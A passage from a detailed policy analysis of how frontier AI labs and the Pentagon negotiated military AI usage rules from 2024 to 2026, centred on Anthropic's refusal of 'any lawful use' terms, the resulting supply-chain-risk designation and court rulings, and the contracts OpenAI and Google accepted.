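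OpenAI's rules still banned "military and warfare" uses at that point, although Microsoft had been offering OpenAI's models to government customers since June. The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024 and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had about $100 million to try out the technology. The same month, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a generative AI toolkit with checks for project managers based on the 2020 principles. Developers influenced this guidance mainly because the products they sold had well-known defects, such as inventing facts, that officials had to plan for.

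### The list of prohibited uses

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. An accompanying framework barred the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also had to keep a human "in the loop" when the president was deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

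The nuclear rule repeated almost word for word a commitment in the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which came out a month before ChatGPT. Some of the other prohibitions only restated existing law.

Neither of Anthropic's later red lines was on the list. An agency could still have bought location data on millions of Americans and used a model to analyse it, as long as it did not single people out for their politics or religion. The Pentagon continued to regulate autonomous weapons under its own directive.

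The labs have a stronger claim to have influenced part of the memorandum itself. It made the AI Safety Institute, then a small body in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for voluntary tests of new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute eight weeks earlier, so Biden was turning an arrangement they had already accepted into policy. But the tests assessed how dangerous a model was and did not limit what soldiers could do with it.

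### The labs change their own rules

While officials were writing these documents, the labs were relaxing their usage policies. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare". It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to allow work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of the year it had agreed to help the weapons company Anduril improve defences against drones.

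In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations. A year later it released Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that, in its words, "refuse less when engaging with classified information". In February 2026 Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude, so the exceptions seem to have grown.

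The old bans were very broad. OpenAI's would have ruled out helping a military hospital with its records, and a model that refuses to read classified documents is no use to an intelligence analyst. Still, in 2024 and 2025 the military visibly influenced the labs' rules more than the labs influenced the military's.

### What the July 2025 agreements asked for

The Pentagon's first big contract with an AI lab was a $200 million prototype agreement with OpenAI in June 2025. DefenseScoop reported that officials were already promising more partners. A month later, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office said the deals would also help the companies "understand and address critical national security needs".

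The contracts stayed secret until a lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents, described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). All four companies had agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its strategies for adopting frontier AI. They would brief officials on coming models, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their products. Google also agreed to run seminars on "responsible AI". In return, the companies could receive briefings on military operations and on the Pentagon's future plans for AI.

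The agreements therefore gave the labs a formal role in commenting on strategy. The stated purpose of their feedback, however, was "to ensure that AI capabilities can be delivered and scaled" for military users. A lab could have used these meetings to argue for limits, but neither side has published what the labs said.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. She thought their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and focused on dangers that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. Because the labs know their models better than anyone else, it is more important for the Pentagon to check what they report. DefenseScoop asked how the CDAO had vetted the four companies' models before the awards but did not get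 a full answer.

Some people also worked for both the AI industry and the government. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council when Biden signed his memorandum, now worked for Anthropic. In *Cracking the Code*, the transcript of an Aspen Security Forum panel, Chhabra says that labs and the Defense Department need to work out together how to use AI agents in war, and that he supports the administration's pursuit of "AI dominance".

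The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has warned that industry leaders are gaining a larger role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, criticizes similar conflicts of interest in the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced that autumn. On this view, the labs may have plenty of influence and be using it to increase their sales.

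### The January 2026 memo

Six months after the four labs agreed to comment on Pentagon strategy, Hegseth issued a new strategy that overrode their usage policies. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) sets out seven projects to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force, including one to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Several of its orders directly affected developers.

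| Order | Deadline | What it means for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services | 180 days, or 8 July 2026 | Their usage policies no longer bind the military |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days, or 9 April 2026 | Models must pass a new test of political neutrality |
| Deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | None given | Fast delivery becomes a main criterion for winning contracts |
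| Bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo | None given | Older safeguards they rely on may change |
| Create a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" | None given | Officials can waive requirements that are not in statute |

Hegseth argued mainly for speed. He called military AI a race that would last for the foreseeable future, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its users intend. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and counted testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove if they caused delays.

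Hegseth's argument has some merit, because commercial models improve so quickly that a two-year approval process would leave soldiers with obsolete software, which may also be less reliable. But he offered no estimate of either risk. He ordered officials to measure how fast they deployed AI, how much people used it and what it did for the mission, but the unclassified text contains no order to count errors. He also compared speed and alignment as if they were separate, when a planning tool that misreads its instructions can slow a headquarters down.

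The memo gave developers much of what a software company would want. OpenAI had asked the government in March 2025 to speed up its security approvals for AI tools, and in the memo Hegseth ordered faster approvals and monthly progress reports. This suggests OpenAI may have had some influence, although defense contractors of all kinds had complained about slow approvals for years. The memo explicitly rejected only one part of the labs' work, the usage policies they had written to restrain customers.

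Defense One (2026) explained that under the new wording AI would have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general. The deadline for the contract wording passed in July, but the department does not appear to have published a standard clause. A separate government clause, described in Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*, suggests how broad such terms can be. It licenses the government to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", without defining the phrase, and the contractor cannot revoke the licence during the contract.

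### Who should set the rules

Pentagon officials objected to the labs' limits on both principled and practical grounds. They thought Anthropic's terms would give a private company too much influence over critical government work, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Voters can replace a president and Congress can defund a programme, but neither can replace a lab's chief executive. With four vendors and four usage policies, officers could also find that one model answers a request that another refuses, and any vendor could change its policy during a war.

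Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said the Pentagon's contracts referred to "certain existing legal authorities" and to safety mechanisms both sides had agreed on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. On this account, laws that apply to every vendor protect the public, and the labs can still contribute technical safeguards.

Altman accepted roughly this division of labour when he told staff that operational decisions were not theirs. According to someone at the meeting, he also said that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's guidance on fitting models into its systems and that the company could design its own safeguards (IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*).

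The argument would be stronger if elected representatives had set the rules. Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons or on using AI to analyse Americans' commercially available data, so "any lawful use" leaves many of the choices to the department. Directive 3000.09 and the ethics principles are internal policy, and Hegseth's new board can waive such requirements. An appointed official ordered the removal of vendors' limits by memo. Rosen agrees with the Pentagon that company contracts are a poor way to govern military AI, but she objects that officials and OpenAI negotiated their safeguards in private, without oversight from Congress.

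A company does not make military policy by declining to sell a product, because the Pentagon can buy from another supplier or ask Congress for powers to compel the first one. The objection that it does is stronger once commanders depend on the product, since the vendor's rules can then determine what they are able to do.

The department still wants developers to restrain other customers. In June 2026 Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could turn into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was worried about cyber weapons and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example.

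### The working group

On 2 March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from the frontier labs, the cloud companies and the department's policy and operations staff. OpenAI expected the group to become an important forum on privacy, national security and what new models could do.

There is no obvious public record that the group has met. It may have met privately, but nobody has published a membership list, an agenda or a recommendation. Researchers can read the Defense Innovation Board's minutes to see who argued for what in the 2020 ethics principles. If the revised Directive 3000.09 contains something the labs wanted, outsiders will have no such record to check.

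Labs have had more success changing individual contracts. OpenAI got its extra surveillance wording in March after Altman approached the under secretary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI also says it persuaded the department to delete a demand for "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) found that the government's lawyer confirmed the version containing that demand as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even if OpenAI is right, deleting the demand from its contract does not limit how the Pentagon uses Grok or Gemini.

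### The confidential White House process

Developers have had a larger part in separate rules on model safety. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which the government can examine advanced models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a classified process for testing the models' abilities and a government access period of up to 30 days. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

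The cut from 90 days to 30 is one of the changes that developers are most likely to have brought about. They had an obvious interest in it, since two extra months is a long delay when rivals release new models every few weeks. Without the drafts and the comments on them, outsiders can't tell which company asked for the cut, or whether officials decided for themselves that 90 days was impractical.

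The rest of the process is mostly secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that in August the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures while lawmakers criticized its "ad-hoc" strategy. By mid-October the administration had still not released its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

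On 29 September the White House added a second executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president presented them as proof that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six frontier developers are involved, and a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

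If that happens, developers will write rules as well as comment on them. As with private security companies, the rules would probably have little force unless customers insisted on them, and the US government is a big enough customer to do so. But the standards would cover how companies build and protect their models, so a lab could meet all of them and still have no say in whether an officer uses its model to choose targets.

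### GenAI.mil

In the same period the Pentagon made itself less dependent on any one lab. Michael has described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and that they could lose access to it, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their technology on military networks for "lawful operational use", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Hegseth's January memo had also ordered program managers to buy AI systems with interchangeable parts, so that another company could replace a component without the original contractor's help.

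The Pentagon applied the same idea to office work with GenAI.mil. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, but the dispute over Anthropic's limits kept Claude out. An official quoted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) said the department wanted an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

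A lab has little bargaining power when it threatens to leave the portal, but the models on it can still differ in what they refuse. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI was offering the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard guardrails. A lab can influence some everyday uses through what its model refuses, without changing policy, but only until users who dislike a refusal switch to another model.

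Replacing a supplier is still slower than the Pentagon would like. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, but the Pentagon took nearly nine months to add the second and third vendors to the portal, even though both had accepted his terms. Both are cleared there only for sensitive unclassified material. ChatGPT's main uses include planning documents, logistics and administration, but not the classified work for which commanders had relied on Claude.

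## Anthropic's refusal of "any lawful use" and what followed

Commanders relied on Claude for classified work partly because Anthropic was, according to Amodei, the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through partners such as Palantir.

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon than about any other lab's dealings with it, because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its emails and memos in court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in Anthropic's favour, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out much of this record.

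Until late 2025, officials seem to have been content with Anthropic and its rules. A Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top-secret facility clearance. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

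Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two exclusions. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, and the system could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on millions of Americans, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from someone else, as Microsoft learned about Unit 8200 from the Guardian.

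### Three months of emails

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from December until early March.

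Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. On surveillance, he argued that the law was out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to piece them together, but a powerful model could do so for the whole population. He also warned Michael that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

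He argued that today's models make too many mistakes to control weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not oppose them on principle.

Michael argued that the law already set the limits, and that Anthropic should trust the department to follow it. He also had a practical objection. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the two exclusions. Still, an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to approve an exception, so Michael had good reason to want exceptions settled in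 advance.

### The Maduro operation

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic put into the court record press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael told the courts that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that the question made the department seriously doubt that Anthropic would leave its software running.

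It is still unclear what the executive asked. Lin could not tell from the record whether the worry was about Claude's competence, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and he wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted this use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use. The D.C. Circuit took the episode more seriously in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the case Anthropic lost. The judges described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use that left the Pentagon unsure Claude would work when needed.

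Officials had been demanding "all lawful uses" for months before the Maduro operation, so the operation did not start the quarrel, but it does show a danger of supplying through an integrator. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude, and asking Palantir was one of the few ways it could find out whether its customers were keeping to the rules. The question reached the Pentagon second-hand, and Michael listed it among his reasons for treating the company as a threat. In the game described earlier, the supplier incurs c, the cost of complaining, only if it complains, but Anthropic seems to have incurred it by asking a question.

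### The ultimatum

Hegseth's January memo made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory for new contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that he had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over the department.

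He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and to keep Claude available until the move was complete.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

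Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before such a designation, but Michael ran research and engineering and was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

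### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He said the Pentagon would then be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic replied that it had no way to do this. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model on a classified system, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The model also does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

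The government produced no evidence to the contrary and soon changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second sworn statement, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers then told Lin that access to a model already in use was not the department's "true concern".

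The concern about new versions is more reasonable. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Testers can try only a small fraction of what officers might ask, so they could miss a new refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May.

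But the same is true of every other developer's models, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI "black box". It said it did not trust the company. Signing the contract would not have solved that problem, because the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the Pentagon's contractual rights. If Michael believed this on 2 March, it is hard to see why he was still trying to close a deal on 4 March.

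Anthropic's defence also exposed how weak its red lines were. To show that it could not sabotage Claude, the company had to show that it could not detect or stop a forbidden use. While Claude was on classified networks, the two exclusions depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws. Challenges under one of them must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

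| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| First decision | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Left the ban in force, 8 April |
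| Final decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | Officials should have given it | Notice afterwards was enough |

Lin held that a company that openly insists on its terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. She also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic steps, and she found no sign that he had. An obvious one was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors' other dealings with the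 company. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority attributed the ban to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not to its public advocacy. Michael's memo supports both explanations. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it used the negotiations for publicity. But he called the dispute "potentially manageable" at the start, and the publicity came later, which fits Lin's account somewhat better.

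### What "manipulate" means

The appeal depended mostly on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law lists four things somebody might do to a product to deny or disrupt its use: sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, quotes both definitions.

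Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates the product because it trains Claude to behave in certain ways, and it denies the user a function because that training makes Claude refuse some tasks. No bad motive is required, Katsas wrote, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He answered the kill switch point by saying that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". It would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape each of them.

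Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion through deception, not a contractor honestly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

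The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one verb, which suggests that the others don't all need malice. But judges often read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind.

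The majority's reading could cover most of the software industry, since nearly every vendor updates its products and restricts how customers use them. The defense secretary must still find that a ban is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. But the judges accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" to avoid the delay of examining each use of Claude, so this requirement may not restrain him much.

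Katsas's reading also affects the argument for supplying a military in order to keep safeguards running. On that reading, a supplier is a risk because it can block requests. A company that signs the "any lawful use" clause and has written limits it can't enforce is therefore safer from designation than one whose limits work.

The two rulings are compatible, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic therefore cannot supply the Pentagon, directly or as a subcontractor, but Lin's ruling removed the wider bans covering civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

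On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

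### Who needed whom

The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon depended heavily on Claude during the Iran campaign. The military confirmed only that it was using "advanced AI tools" against Iran and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, or until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. A department that thinks a supplier is dangerous would not normally keep its software for six months during a war unless it thought removing it quickly would be worse.

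This dependence gave Anthropic little leverage. The Pentagon would have suffered most from a sudden withdrawal, and Amodei had promised to avoid one. That was responsible, since troops were relying on the software, and Trump had threatened to force the company to cooperate anyway. But the promise meant Hegseth could reject Anthropic's terms and keep Claude while he looked for a replacement. The two sides were therefore bargaining over what the Pentagon would lose after those six months, when it expected to have alternatives. By 1 May it had signed agreements with seven other companies.

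The military's dependence on Claude also counted against Anthropic in court. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban in April, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of "vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But they conceded that the designation might be unlawful, as National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted.

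Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would have been ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement and about a ninth of the revenue it expected in 2026. Hegseth had made leaving far more expensive than losing the contract alone, as the penalty for leaving does in the game described earlier.

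More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures in the first weeks. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But within a month Lin blocked the measures she was reviewing, and the worst losses did not happen. The government's lawyers later pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had grown, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had stepped in.

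Refusing was therefore financially manageable for Anthropic, which was rich, had mostly civilian customers and quickly won an injunction. A smaller firm that depended on defense work might have had to sign by 5 p.m. on the Friday. Anthropic could still lose business because of the September ruling, even where the court did not forbid it. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

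The government still wants those products. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Anthropic evidently still had something officials could not easily get elsewhere. There is no public sign that it used Mythos to win back its two exclusions.

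### Did the red lines spread?

The refusal did not change the Pentagon's terms. Its May agreements allowed "lawful operational use", and Hegseth has not adopted either of Anthropic's exclusions as policy. Any wider success must be with other companies, their employees or members of Congress.

Employees responded first. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that some OpenAI and Google employees filed in their own names at the D.C. Circuit, after the staff letter backing the company. Filing it took some courage, since their employers were competing for the same work. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI in public.

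During the dispute, Altman also said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Given the timing, Anthropic's stand probably pushed him to take a public position. The statement was easy to make, and what OpenAI's contract allows is better evidence of whether the company holds to those limits.

Anthropic's other supporters in court included 149 former judges, retired military officers, investors and trade associations. Many of them defended a contractor's freedom to refuse a term without the government branding it a security threat, which is a narrower position than support for the red lines. The trade associations' members feared that the government could treat them the same way. A company could share that concern and still sell a model for autonomous weapons. The Catholic theologians came closer to endorsing Anthropic's position itself, which they said conforms with Catholic teaching, according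 to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon at the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a fair objection to a supplier that adds limits once commanders depend on it, but it applies less well to Anthropic, because the two exclusions were in its terms from the start and the Pentagon asked for a change.

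The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its rules on autonomous weapons in June, about three months after the designation. The timing is only weak evidence that the dispute influenced the rules, because the committee writes a defense bill every year and a similar emphasis on human judgment has been in Directive 3000.09 since 2012. Anthropic wanted a ban on fully autonomous use until models become reliable enough, and the committee did not adopt one.

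New limits on surveillance would be just as hard to credit to Anthropic, because members of both parties already objected to the government buying Americans' data without a warrant, as Amodei noted when he refused Hegseth's terms. The evidence would be stronger if a sponsor said the dispute was the reason for a bill, or if a clause copied the wording Michael had rejected. Congress has still passed no general law on either of the uses that Anthropic refused.

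Amodei had been making Anthropic's arguments to Michael in private since December. The company's refusal and subsequent lawsuit put a good deal of information on the public record. Legislators can now read what each side proposed, what a developer can and cannot see on a classified network, and how quickly officials assembled their case. The labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms have published selected clauses from their agreements.

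## The contracts OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its agreement with the Pentagon. Most of what outsiders know about Google's contract comes from a report in The Information, summarised in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Both companies say they share Anthropic's red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. But both accepted the lawful-use wording that Anthropic had refused, so how strong their red lines are depends on the other clauses.

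OpenAI reached its deal on Friday 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. The following Monday, it announced extra wording on surveillance. Google signed an amendment to its existing $200 million contract on 27 April.

| | OpenAI (27 February, amended 2 March) | Google (27 April, as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law and with safety and oversight protocols | "Any lawful government purpose" |
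| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; since March, no intentional domestic surveillance, even with purchased data | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Weapons | The model will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | The model should not serve autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
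| Where the model runs | Only in the cloud, not on drones or vehicles | Classified networks; few details are public |
| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them if the government asks |
| Company staff | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | Not known |
| Company's power to object | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach | No right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions |

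On paper, Google's weapons clause covers more than OpenAI's because it includes choosing targets. OpenAI's applies only if the model directs a weapon "independently" and existing rules require human control. Directive 3000.09, the policy OpenAI cites, allows some weapons to fire without a human's approval, so OpenAI's clause may not cover them. But Google's clause uses "should not" rather than OpenAI's "will not", and experts told Nolan that Google's wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

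OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen its limits. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman finds limited support for this in the published text. The reference to Directive 3000.09 includes a date, 25 January 2023, which suggests the parties meant that version. The surveillance clause simply lists several laws, an executive order and "applicable DoD directives", which could easily mean whichever directives are in force when the clause is applied.

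The clause on safety filters is probably the most important difference. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He saw no such requirement in OpenAI's terms, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

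### The other suppliers

xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar lawful-use terms, Nolan reports, but outsiders know little about the wording. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained include an OpenAI amendment of 27 February with a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Google and xAI papers have no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

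Some suppliers could do little to enforce a limit even if they had one. Reflection, which also signed with the Pentagon, makes open-source AI, according to DW. If the military runs an open model on its own computers, it can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Nvidia mostly sells chips, which have no usage filter. The Intercept cites a New York Times description of fully autonomous drones guided by software running on Nvidia chips.

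Google did turn down one military project that year. The Pentagon was offering $100 million in prizes for technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. On 11 February Google told the government it was dropping out, citing a lack of resources. Internal records seen by Bloomberg show the decision followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

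Google abstained from this use without complaining, so officials who thought the company was short of engineers had no reason to change the project. Eleven weeks later Google signed a contract that would probably let the Pentagon use Gemini to help write similar software.

### An analyst with purchased location data

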